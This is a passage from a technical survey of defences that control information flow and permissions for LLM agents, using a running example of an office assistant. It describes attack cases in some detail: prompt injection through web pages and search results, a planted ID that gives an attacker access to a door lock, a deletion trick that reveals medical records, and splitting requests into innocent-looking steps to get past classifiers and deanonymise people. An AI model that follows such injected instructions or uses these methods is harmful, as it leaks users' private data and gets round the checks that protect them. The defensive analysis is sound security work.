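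Better models can't recover all of that loss, because some of the refusals are correct under the policy. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context window untrusted, so the runtime refuses the transfer. On the travel tasks, by contrast, the basic planner beat FIDES by 73% to 41% with GPT-4o. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context window as long as they didn't send out confidential data, so hiding the data made the tasks harder with no benefit.

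Hidden data also led the agent to guess. In one banking task, a user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The transaction descriptions were in variables that the agent never opened. It saw a large amount, judged it suspicious, and changed the password. No untrusted text had influenced the agent, so the call was permissible, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

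The absence of successful attacks is less impressive because of how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark uses it. A company would have to choose its labels before it knew where attackers would put their text.

Ana has further reasons to be careful with these results. The tested version hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, and it left out the restricted answer types, so it didn't test the separation of plan, budget and salary file described above. Its rule for email was also permissive. If a message broke the rule on permitted flows, the runtime still sent it as long as no untrusted text had reached the context window. This is a form of "robust declassification", which assumes that a disclosure nobody has manipulated is probably intentional. That assumption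 is reasonable when the concern is an attacker, but it doesn't account for honest mistakes. If the assistant had read only the plan and the budget, this rule would have let it tell Carla that money is short. Costa and colleagues also define a strict policy that requires both a permitted flow and a context window free of untrusted text, but in the tests they applied it only to adding people to a calendar event.

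The tested rule on trusted actions also had a gap, because it checked what had influenced the choice of call but not where the arguments came from. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) exploited the same kind of gap in CaMeL, a related design that fixes the sequence of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. The owner of a smart home asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using her ID from a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent made exactly the calls in its plan, but gave the attacker access to the door. A rule that required a trusted ID would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the legitimate request, because the daughter's real ID came from the message too.

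### What the guarantee covers

FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which concerns direct flows of data. Take one particular sequence of tool calls, and let g be its combined effect on everything the tools store, including people's inboxes. Then for any two states of the stored data d₁ and d₂,

if d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same to the outsider.

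Suppose Carla is the outsider, and d₁ and d₂ differ only in one engineer's salary. If the assistant makes the same calls in both cases, Carla must receive the same messages, so no part of the salary can have flowed into them.

The guarantee does not cover what Carla can learn from which calls the assistant makes. Ana might ask it to invite Carla to a meeting if the project is over budget. The invitation contains no figures, but if Carla knows about the arrangement, she can infer from it that the project is over budget. The timing and size of messages can also leak information. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out leaks through the agent's choice of calls, but it would also prevent the assistant from sending Carla anything, even the plan, after reading the budget. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive and point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for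 tracking private data on phones, also track only direct flows.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits actions that reveal sensitive data. In one example, an assistant holds a man's mental health records, and his former wife wants them. She creates a shared page that mixes true and invented statements about him, then asks the assistant to tidy it by deleting whatever does not match the records. The assistant writes nothing confidential, but she can tell that the remaining statements are true. When the defence was a set of detailed consent rules in the model's prompt, the attack revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items. FIDES might refuse the deletions because an outsider wrote the page, but explicit secrecy alone would not prevent them.

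The guarantee also depends on correct labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels, and the software that carries them, among the components a system has to trust. Costa and colleagues took an email's readers to be its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Listing too many readers is more dangerous than listing too few. If Carla was once given access to the budget folder and nobody removed her, the budget's label will include her and the note will pass every check. The default label for what the user types can also be wrong. If Ana writes "mention that we're $40,000 over" in her request, FIDES treats the figure as public unless someone gives the request a stricter label.

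### Labels on tools and agents

Labelling every file and message is a lot of work. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases instead. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program, whatever the program's owner would allow. Each tool has five attributes: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they contain personal data. In the researchers' tests, a language model proposed the labels and people checked them.

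While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph whose nodes are the user, agents, tools and databases, and whose arrows show how information moves between them. Each rule specifies a path through the graph and what to do if that path appears. For example, one rule blocks any call that changes something of moderate or high sensitivity if a path leads to it from an unvetted outside source. Another blocks sending email once a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data.

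The graph is most useful when several agents work together. Ji and colleagues describe a search agent from an outside developer whose hidden instructions make it ask the other agents to unlock the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent accepts requests from other agents and unlocks the door. A check on the lock agent alone would allow the call, because that agent is authorized to use the lock. In the graph, an arrow leads from the unvetted search agent to the lock, so a rule can refuse the call.

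Labels on tools are too coarse for Ana's note because the same file tool opens both the plan and the salary file. If the tool has the label for highly sensitive personal data, reading the plan will block every email. Without that label, reading the salary file won't block any. Rules can also match a tool's arguments, so an administrator could write a rule that names the salary file, but would have to do the same for each sensitive file. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

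SEAgent limits over-restriction by clearing the graph and the context window after each request. Otherwise, a web search in the morning could block an unrelated email in the afternoon. Clearing only the graph would be dangerous, because an instruction from the search could remain in the context window with no record of its source. If the next request depends on earlier work, a separate model selects relevant entries from a stored history, and SEAgent restores them unaltered, together with their arrows. The user's earlier instructions therefore return only if that model selects them.

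Ji and colleagues report that no attack in InjecAgent or AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, and that SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But they measured task completion on two other benchmarks, so the results don't show how much work SEAgent would allow on the tasks used in the attack tests, under the same rules.

### Labels on individual records

FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues designed as a defence against their own attacks, tracks individual sensitive records such as an email or a medical note. It works in four steps:

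1. Before the agent starts, the system registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. It can take these from the sender of an email or the access list of a document.
2. When the agent reads something, code outside the model compares the result with the registered records and notes which ones the agent has now seen.
3. If the agent writes a summary of two records, the summary inherits the restrictions of both, which is the join again.
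4. When the agent tries to write or share anything, the code looks up the recipient. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and stops messages to blocked ones. For anyone else, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed text, and answers with one word, safe or blocked.

The last step is declassification by a model, the checker, which could solve Ana's problem with the salary file. Even after the assistant had opened that file, the checker could compare a note drawn from the plan with the salary records, find nothing in common, and let it go to Carla. It may also recognise "money is short" as a paraphrase of the budget. But releasing data again depends on a model's judgement. Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never sends protected information to an unauthorized recipient unless the checker makes a mistake, but the proof puts no bound on how often that happens.

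The checker made few mistakes in tests. Across eight kinds of attack, agents using FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. FlowSeal cut the leak rate under the clean-up attack from 75.6% to 2.3%. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal and 75.9% with the most permissive rival defence, which leaked far more. FlowSeal also worked with real Gmail and Notion accounts, where the clean-up attack revealed 34.7% of items under another defence and none under FlowSeal.

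The tracking narrows down which records matter, but the checker has to make nearly all the useful distinctions. When the researchers replaced the checker with one that blocked everything, the agents completed no harmless tasks, because none of the recipients was on the trusted list and the data owners did not answer requests for permission. When the replacement approved everything, leaks in one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

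FlowSeal also withheld data that it should have shared. In a separate test, the requests were legitimate and the owner was willing to agree. Agents delivered the records in 32.7% of cases under FlowSeal, compared with 61% to 87% under the other defences. The main reason was that agents under FlowSeal asked the owner for permission less often.

Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their experiments because it did not fit their benchmarks, so these results do not compare the two systems. They also write that FIDES relies on the model to enforce its policies, but in the FIDES design ordinary code checks each call. The two systems also address different dangers. FlowSeal's tests exclude prompt injection, so they give little evidence of how the checker would handle an instruction on the supplier's page to answer "safe". An outsider might also split one fact across several messages that each look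 harmless, which is a form of the wider problem of inference from combined data.

### Finding influence after the event

If Carla turns out to know about the budget, Ana's employer will want to find out which message revealed it and where that message's content came from, not just whether the forbidden flow was possible. NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), reconstructs this from the agent's logs by looking for evidence that a particular source influenced a particular action. It does not block anything itself.

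NeuroTaint first searches the arguments of the tool call for traces of the source. When a tool returns a web page, NeuroTaint can append a unique code to it, and if that code turns up in an email, the email clearly contains some of the page. If there is no such code, NeuroTaint looks for shared wording and then for similar meaning, comparing the message with the whole source and with short pieces of it. It checks short pieces because a comparison with the whole source could miss a small match, such as a two-line explanation for a delay in a long budget document.

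If none of this finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source affected the agent's choice of action. It replaces the source with a neutral sentence, such as a report that a search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, a poisoned search result told an agent to send its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The findings need not contain any of the instruction's wording, but comparing the original history with the altered one can still identify the search result as the cause. Explicit secrecy leaves out this kind of influence, but NeuroTaint's finding depends on a language model's estimate of what would have happened.

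NeuroTaint also follows data through an agent's long-term memory. Ana's assistant might save a summary of the budget on Monday and use it on Thursday in a message to Carla. If the runtime keeps its labels only during a session, nothing will mark Thursday's message as derived from the budget. NeuroTaint saves a record of the source with the text and restores it when the agent retrieves the text. A system that enforces labels would need to do the same.

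Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow from a source to a sensitive action. Its precision was 0.921 and its recall 0.935, which means it found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. FIDES did badly partly because it was not built for this task. It treats any path from a source to an action as a possible flow, which is sensible for a system that must refuse when in doubt but produces false alarms when the task is to identify actual influence. Cai and colleagues also count the redirected findings as a flow that FIDES misses. Yet as Costa and colleagues describe FIDES, a search result that reached the context window would have made the context untrusted, and the rule on trusted actions would then have refused the call without establishing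 what caused it.

Missing 13 flows in 200 may be acceptable in an audit, where the alternative is to read the logs by hand. NeuroTaint would be a poor basis for deciding whether to send Ana's note, because an attacker could keep rewording an instruction until NeuroTaint missed it. The audit could still help her employer correct the labels. If it repeatedly found budget information in messages to suppliers, someone could check whether the budget's list of readers was wrong or whether the assistant could send mail without going through the enforcement point.

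## Permitted data that reveals forbidden information when combined

Accurate labels do not protect a salary that a reader can work out from files he is allowed to open. Suppose Ben may see the total annual pay of Ana's team, while only Ana may see individual salaries. The total is 400,000 for five people in January and 470,000 for six in February. The staff list, which Ben may also read, shows one arrival and nobody leaving. If nobody else's pay changed, the newcomer earns

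470,000 − 400,000 = 70,000

Ben asks Ana's assistant why staff costs rose, and it replies that the new engineer earns 70,000. The assistant inferred this from the two totals and the staff list, without opening the salary file. Ana and Ben may both read those sources, so the join labels the reply {Ana, Ben} and the enforcement point allows it. Learning something forbidden by combining individually permitted pieces is called aggregation inference.

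### Where the salary escaped

A total is a sum of salaries, so the join would have given it the salary file's label, {Ana}. Ben can read the January and February totals only because someone declassified them, reasonably judging that a sum over five or six people hides each person's pay. That was true of each total alone, but nobody considered the two together, and a file's label cannot record what the file reveals when combined with another.

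Tallam puts the general question this way. Given permitted inputs d₁ to dⱼ and a way of combining them, f, is the result

r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ)

permitted for the person who asked? Tallam considers this unsolved in the general case and gives three reasons why agents make it harder. The function f is a neural network that nobody has formally specified, the agent may find new sources as it works, and the person asking may not know which sources contributed.

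Ben already had all the numbers and could have done the subtraction himself. The secret was exposed when he received the second total, so stopping the assistant from revealing the salary would be a partial remedy at best. But people don't make most such inferences, because they would have to find the documents, notice that they fit together and work out the answer. An agent can do all of this while answering an ordinary question from someone who wasn't looking for a salary.

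### Trackers, compilations and the Chinese Wall

Designers of statistical databases met the problem in the 1970s. A statistical database answers questions about groups but not about individuals, and the obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups, or about groups so large that they leave out only a few people. Dorothy Denning, whose lattice of labels appeared in 1976, showed with Peter Denning and Schwartz in *The Tracker* (1979) how little this helps. Take a company of 100 people, 40 of them in London, whose pay system answers only for groups of 10 to 90. A user who wants the pay of one newcomer, N, asks for four totals:

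pay(London or N) + pay(not London or N) − pay(London) − pay(not London) = pay(N)

The first two totals together count N twice and everyone else once. The last two together count everyone once, so subtracting them from the first two leaves only N's pay. Each of the four groups has at least 40 members, and the user doesn't need to know where N works. The pay totals for Ana's team work the same way, with two months in place of two offices.

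A database can resist this with query auditing, which means it records the totals it has given and refuses any further total that would let the user solve for one person's salary. It can check for this because each total is an equation in the unknown salaries.

US Executive Order 13526 (2009) addresses a similar problem in government documents. It allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal a sensitive relationship that none reveals alone, while the individual items stay unclassified. The same rule on Ana's team would let Ben read either total, but only Ana could read text that draws on both totals and the staff list.

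*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a model for firms that advise competing clients, in which permission depends on what a person has already read. An adviser may start with any bank's files, but after reading them she may not open a rival bank's. She may still open an oil company's. A further rule restricts what she writes, because she could otherwise copy the bank's secrets into the oil company's folder, where a colleague who advises the rival bank might read them. If Ana's firm treated the two pay totals as rivals, Ben could not read February's after reading January's.

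### What carries over to free text

Query auditing works because a database query has an exact meaning, which a sentence in a status note usually lacks. Instead of stating February's total, the assistant could write that payroll grew by 17.5%, which lets Ben calculate the same 70,000 once he has January's figure. It could also write that the whole increase went to one hire. An auditor would have to turn each sentence into an equation and guess what else Ben knows, including what he has heard in conversation. Auditing is still useful earlier, when the assistant sends a structured query to the payroll database.

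Compilation rules need no such translation, because they apply to sources, not wording. The runtime records which files the assistant has read, so a few lines of code can give a named combination a stricter label than the join does. Naming the combinations is harder. A store of 1,000 files contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and revealing the salary took three sources. A person has to pick out the few dangerous ones, and the rule will then also block harmless texts that use the same files. A person also has to write the policies for PCAS, a monitor that records which results depend on which tool calls. Tallam reports that PCAS raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%.

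The Chinese Wall carries over fairly well to agents, and in one respect it suits them better than people, because the runtime can clear an agent's context window while an adviser can't forget a bank's accounts. AgentCap already refuses a token that would complete a forbidden combination within one session. In the pay example, this check would fail if the assistant told Ben January's total in one session and February's in another, because neither session would contain both. To catch this, the runtime would need a record of what each recipient has received, including through channels the assistant never uses.

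Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, survey privacy controls for agents and conclude that only information-flow control covers both leaks that build up over several steps and inference across sessions. They recommend it to builders who can adopt only one advanced mechanism. The pay example suggests that information-flow control also needs a rule about combinations. Labels can follow January's total into a later summary, but because Ben may read each source, the combined label will still let him read the summary. To prevent this, someone must add a compilation rule that restricts the combination, using the record of sources that information-flow control supplies.

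### What agents have combined in tests

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested office requests that sound routine but lead to a plan that breaks company policy. A language model wrote the requests for 14 scenarios in finance, security and personnel, then split each request into three steps for separate agents. Two safety classifiers passed all 42 steps. A plan counted as a successful attack if one model rated it a violation and another could name the policy clause it broke. Ten of the 14 plans met both conditions. This 71% success rate is the most cited figure on this subject, but most of the successful attacks involved something other than combining permitted data.

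Tallam cites this as direct evidence of aggregation inference, but only three scenarios were designed to test the combination of individually permitted data. Most of the others involved sending data to the wrong place, collecting too much of it or changing something without approval. In the only clear case of the three, a request that joined each employee's salary, performance and disciplinary records succeeded. Another scenario did not count because the checking model was unsure. The third counted, although its harm was visible in a single step.

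It is also doubtful that each step was harmless on its own. Ahad and colleagues argue that no better classifier of single steps could close the gap, but a language model they used to check for violations within single steps found at least one in each of the 14 plans. The study therefore shows only that the two classifiers missed these plans. The agents were also simulated, and no plan ran in a working company system.

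Evidence from re-identification is stronger. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gave agents interview transcripts without names and told them to identify the speaker using up to ten web searches. For 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, the agents produced 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities, so some matches may be wrong and the agents may have missed others. An earlier study of the same interviews, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works and found that splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks bypassed the models' safeguards.

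To measure success against known identities, Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones (49.3% accuracy). The five best model configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. This rate does not apply to the general population, because all the subjects had introduced themselves on a public forum and linked to pages about their work, which made them easier to find than most people.

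The join offers no protection here, because the transcript and the web pages are both public and combining them gives the label "public". No compilation rule could list the relevant combinations either, because the data that completes each one may be anywhere on the web.

Wen and Li then tried several protections on 143 transcripts that at least one configuration had solved. The figures are averages over 12 configurations.

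| Protection | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar identifiers | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marked as revealing | 35.1% |
| Replacing revealing details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking does little because a role, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. After masking, at least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the sample. False details work better, but they make the transcript less reliable as a record, and some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. The instruction has the best result in the table, but it changed the agents' answers more than their search results. Among responses that withheld the name, 37% came from agents whose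 searches had already returned it, and 58% still described the person in substantial detail. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can also omit the instruction.

Profiling works in the opposite direction, from a name to facts about the person. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and affiliation and assembles a profile from public traces. The paper reports that over 90% of the facts were accurate and that each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The accuracy figure doesn't measure how much of a person's life the agent uncovered. The price matters more for access rules. Some of this information was safe in practice because collecting it took a skilled person hours, and a rule written under that assumption may now permit too much.

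### Agents that are dangerous together

Permissions can combine just as data can. Suppose Ana's firm has a review agent that approves requests to open the salary file but cannot open the file itself. A reporting agent can open the file once a request is approved, and it writes the justification that the review agent reads. A least-privilege check would find no excessive permissions in either agent. Yet the reporting agent can influence the decision about its own access, and the review agent controls access to data it can't see.

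Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a test for such arrangements. Least privilege limits what one program may access. Least autonomy also limits what its permissions can bring about together with those of the agents it can influence. The test uses a map of the company as a tree, with the whole firm at the top, at depth 0, and single resources at the bottom. The distance between two actions a and b is

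d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. The procedure then has three main steps:

1. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, and if the greatest distance between anything the first may write and anything the second may read reaches a threshold. Two agents that can message each other count as influencing each other in both directions, and the distance then covers all their actions.
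2. Follow the arrows to find everything each agent can reach through others. Check that its actions, direct and indirect, stay within a distance limit, and that someone has authorized every arrow.
3. Look for dangerous pairs. One kind is an approver that can influence the agent it approves, or the reverse. Another is a chain of influence that connects areas the firm wants to keep apart, such as payments and software releases.

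In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering belong to the same division at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between an action in one and an action in the other is 1.75 × 2⁻³ = 0.21875, which Parisel uses as the example's threshold. Two equally sensitive resources inside one finance unit at depth 3 are only about 0.014 apart.

The theory is useful for reviewing a design before deployment. It finds the approver that a list of file permissions would miss. But the example is made up, and the firm has to choose the threshold and the sensitivity values. Parisel also says that an arrow shows possible influence, not that any data has moved. In a firm where most agents can talk to each other, treating every message channel as two-way influence may flag many ordinary arrangements.

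It would also miss the newcomer's salary. The pay totals and the staff list are probably in neighbouring folders, so the distance between them is close to zero, well below any sensible threshold. Distance in the company tree indicates how widely authority spreads, but it is a poor measure of what two documents reveal together.

When several agents share a task, each may also know only some of the facts that make an action improper. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes violations in which every agent complies with policy as far as it knows. Paraphrasing makes this worse. In one example, an agent summarizes "Project Titan bug fix", which is covered by a confidentiality agreement, as "recent stability improvements", and the next agent cannot tell that the phrase came from restricted information. Like SEAgent, *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks the whole job in one graph, so a check can find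 a forbidden path that no single agent could see. Its labels mark where text came from, so blocking a harmful combination of permitted sources still requires a separate rule.

### Budgets, purposes, sessions and review

A query budget limits what a person can learn in total, however innocent each question is. The crudest version lets Ben see one pay total per quarter. Differential privacy is a more exact one. It adds random noise to each answer so that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the probability of any result. Each answer has a privacy cost, ε, and in the simplest accounting the costs add up:

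total cost = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

When the total reaches the budget, the system stops answering.

The added noise makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. With ε = 1 and salaries of up to 200,000, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 283,000. That would make a team total of 470,000 useless to Ben, but for a company of 5,000 people with a payroll of 390 million, it would be an error of less than 0.1%. Agents also use up a privacy budget quickly because they send many queries for one task. Lahjouji and Colaco list accounting for privacy loss over a whole session as an open problem. No standard method assigns an ε to a sentence such as "the new hire explains the increase".

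Rounding gives no formal guarantee but may suit Ana's team better. Rounded to the nearest 100,000, the totals become 400,000 and 500,000, so Ben can infer only that pay rose by between zero and 200,000. However, he would no longer notice a small overspend.

Purpose limits check whether data is being used for the reason the organisation collected it. Lahjouji and Colaco describe data warehouses that enforce these limits by generating masked views of the data for each declared purpose. Such a limit could stop the assistant from using pay totals to help Ben bargain over his own salary. It would probably not stop the reply about the newcomer, because Ben receives the totals for budget control, which includes explaining a rise in staff costs. The firm also has to approve each new use, which delays worthwhile analyses that nobody foresaw. Writing the limit into the prompt avoids that work but is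 weak protection. Dong and colleagues found that agents disclosed personal details despite an explicit ban.

Separate sessions keep an agent from combining sources, so an agent that sees only February's total can't subtract January's. The same approach would deny web search to an agent that handles anonymous interviews, though Wen and Li found that three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the speakers without search, from what they had learned in training. Separation also removes the benefit of having one assistant read everything, so Ana's assistant could no longer explain a trend across months. Separation fails if the agent's long-term memory connects the sessions, and it doesn't stop a recipient who reads both answers from combining them.

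Reviewing derived results means checking the finished text, or the plan for producing it, before anything is released. Ahad and colleagues combined a model that reviews the whole plan with fixed rules about data flow, and report that the combination detected all ten successful attacks. That result is circular, because a plan counted as a successful attack only if the same model had judged it unsafe. The fixed rules alone caught nine of the ten, which is better evidence. Neither method raised a false alarm on eight harmless plans, but eight is too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a reviewer that wrongly blocked one plan in five would still pass all eight about 17% of the time.

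A reviewer also needs access to a secret to recognise it in a message. FlowSeal's checker compares a message with the sensitive records the agent has read, and the assistant never read the salary file, so the checker would not recognise 70,000 as the newcomer's pay. It could if it were given the file, but then its refusals could leak any salary in the team. Ben could ask the assistant to confirm one figure after another and see which one the checker blocked. To prevent this, the checker would have to block every statement about an individual's pay, true or false.

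Under such a rule, the assistant can still tell Ben that costs rose because the team grew from five people to six. Tallam adds that a partial answer should not be presented as complete, so the assistant should also say that it has left out individual pay. The rule does not stop Ben from opening the two totals himself and subtracting one from the other.

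## Raising and withdrawing permissions during a task

Suppose Ana's firm notices that the two pay totals together reveal a salary, and revokes Ben's access to February's total. An agent working for him may still hold a token issued an hour earlier, when he could read both. The token was correct when the authorization server issued it, and its signature is still valid. Authority is called stale when the reason for granting it no longer holds.

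### How a correct grant goes wrong

Several events could make a grant stale during Ana's task. The assistant may send the note and finish, leaving behind an unneeded token for her mailbox. Ana may decide not to tell Carla anything this week after all. Somebody may reclassify the project plan as internal after a dispute with the supplier. Or the assistant may read the supplier's web page, which makes its permission to open the budget more dangerous even though Ana's wishes and the access lists haven't changed.

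Different parts of the system detect these events. The runtime can detect that the task is over and return the tokens, but it can detect Ana's change of mind only if she types it. The file store has the plan's new access list, but a service that accepts a token without checking the file store will not detect the change. Only the runtime's log records that the assistant has read the web page.

Tallam uses the term "temporal validity" for the requirement that an authorization decision stay correct throughout a long task. This requirement also applies to work already done. Suppose the assistant drafts a note from the plan, and the firm then removes Carla from the plan's readers. If the runtime copied the list of readers into the draft's label when the assistant opened the plan, the label still includes Carla, and the check lets the assistant send her the note. The runtime could prevent this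 by looking up the current readers just before sending, but no similar check can withdraw a note that has already reached her.

Just-in-time access issues a permission when a task requires it and withdraws it soon afterwards, which shortens the period in which the grant can go stale. Companies already use it for human administrators. Parkinson and colleagues describe products that raise someone's permissions for a limited time, either automatically or after approval, depending on the role and the sensitivity of the system. An agent could similarly receive access to the budget for the few minutes it spends on the delayed milestone. The grant still needs a rule for when it ends if nobody withdraws it.

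### Limits on time and limits on use

Most tokens expire at a fixed time. If a service checks only the signature and the expiry time, a revoked token keeps working until then. An agent that makes v calls a second, with a token that has T seconds left, can make up to

v × T

calls after the revocation. At 10 calls a second and 300 seconds, that is 3,000 calls. A person who clicked once a second could make 300, and few people would keep that up. If the token is instead valid for 50 uses, the agent can make at most 50 calls after the revocation, however fast it works.

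Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a proof of this and a simulation. Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, compares tokens with the memory caches in a computer's processors. Each processor keeps its own copy of some data, and the copy is out of date once another processor changes the original. A token is a copy of a permission in the same sense. The proof is short:

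1. The authority issues a token that is good for n uses.
2. It revokes the permission when the agent has used the token k times.
3. The agent can make n − k further calls before it has to ask for a new token.
4. The authority refuses, because its own record shows the revocation.

The agent therefore makes at most n − k unauthorized calls, and so never more than n, regardless of its speed.

The proof assumes that the authority's record is current and that the agent cannot reset or avoid the counter. The second assumption is harder to meet when several servers accept the same token, because they must share one count. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so an assistant with 50-use tokens for four tools could make 200 unauthorized calls, and sub-agents with their own tokens could add to that.

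A token with a limit of 50 uses but no time limit could sit in a log for months and still work. Adding a time limit prevents this. The number of calls after a revocation is then at most the smaller of n and v × T, where n is the use limit, v is the agent's call rate and T is the token's lifetime. With 50 uses and 300 seconds, the agent reaches the use limit first only if it makes more than one call every six seconds. An assistant that takes ten seconds between calls would make only 30 before the token expired.

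Parakhin's simulation compares four ways to end a permission. The authority can broadcast the revocation immediately, the agent can check its permission periodically, or the token can have a time limit or a use limit. The simulation measures time in ticks, which could stand for any fixed interval. The table shows the average number of unauthorized calls over ten runs in two of the three scenarios.

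| Scenario | Broadcast | Periodic check | Time limit | Use limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sales agent making 100 calls per tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| A chain of banking agents that each act in about half of the ticks | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |

In the sales scenario, the use limit did 120 times better than the time limit. This is the worst case for the time limit, because the authority revoked the permission at tick 0, when the token still had all of its 60 ticks left. The ratio follows from the chosen settings (100 × 60 ÷ 50 = 120), and other settings would give a different ratio. The simulation confirms that the program behaves as the formulas predict.

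The use limit had no advantage in the banking scenario. An agent that acts in half of the ticks takes about 120 ticks to reach the 60-use limit, and the time limit was also 120 ticks. The revocation came at tick 100, so the time-limited tokens had only 20 ticks left. Results under the use limit also varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 13.0 calls.

In the third scenario, agents suddenly sped up until an automatic trust score triggered a revocation. They made an average of 2,950.8 unauthorized calls under the time limit and 16.0 under the use limit. However, the time-limited tokens lasted 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so they could not expire. Periodic checks did better than the broadcast here, although the broadcast did better in the other two scenarios.

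Parakhin advises that agents performing more than roughly ten operations a second should not hold tokens limited only by time. This is sensible, provided that the tokens have an expiry time as well as a use limit. Tallam cites Parakhin's work as showing that time-based revocation is wrong for autonomous agents in general, but the banking result doesn't support that broader claim.

A smaller use limit reduces the possible harm but requires more contact with the authority. Parakhin estimates that one call in 50 needs a renewal when the limit is 50, and one in ten when the limit is 10. The alternative is to broadcast revocations as they happen. According to Tallam, AITH, a delegation protocol that Chen proposed in 2026, does this within a second. At 10 calls a second, about ten calls could still get through. A broadcast also has to reach every agent or service that relies on the permission,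 and the system needs a rule for handling any that are offline.

Limiting the number of calls doesn't limit how much harm each one does. Parakhin points out that an attacker could use the remaining calls for the most damaging operations. One email is enough to tell Carla about the budget, so a 50-use limit that suits reading would be far too high for sending. Revoking access also doesn't remove what the agent has already read. If the assistant loses access to the budget after opening it, the figures are still in its context window.

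### The lethal trifecta

Reading the supplier's page does not cause any token to expire, so a system can respond to that event only if it has a rule about what may be combined in one session. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent combined access to private data, untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to send out the private data. Besides email, loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also leak data.

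Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have found leaks of this kind since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. The vendors fixed most of them, usually by closing the channel that let data out. They cannot do that for a user who combines tools from several suppliers, even though each tool may be safe on its own. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

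Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

A session here lasts as long as one context window. If a task needs all three properties without starting a new session, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to collect the user's private mail and forward it. The designer can stop the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by requiring a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

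The rule's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. Willison, posting as simonw, objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input and the power to change things are already harmful together, even without private data. For instance, an assistant that had read only the supplier's page could still send Ben a false message in Ana's name. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst results of prompt injection and says it does not cover lesser ones, such as false information in an answer. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

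### Splitting Ana's task

Ana's request meets all three conditions. The supplier's page is untrusted. The budget and the salary file are sensitive, as is the plan, which only three people may read. The mail tool can reach people outside the firm. Limiting it to Ben and Carla prevents the agent from emailing anyone else, but the page may belong to Carla's employer. If so, that company could plant an instruction on the page to quote the budget, and the agent would send the budget to the company by emailing Carla.

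The runtime could divide the work among three sessions, each with a fresh context window:

| Session | What it reads | What it can send |
|---|---|---|
| Web | The supplier's page | One delivery date, returned to the runtime |
| Note to Ben | Plan, budget and delivery date | A message to Ben |
| Note to Carla | Plan and delivery date | A message to Carla |

The web session can send requests to outside sites, but it has no private file to leak. The other two sessions never see the page. If the web session returned a paragraph of text, that text could carry an injected instruction, and the later sessions would again combine all three properties. A date in a fixed format, like the restricted answers in FIDES, has no room for an instruction, though it may still be wrong.

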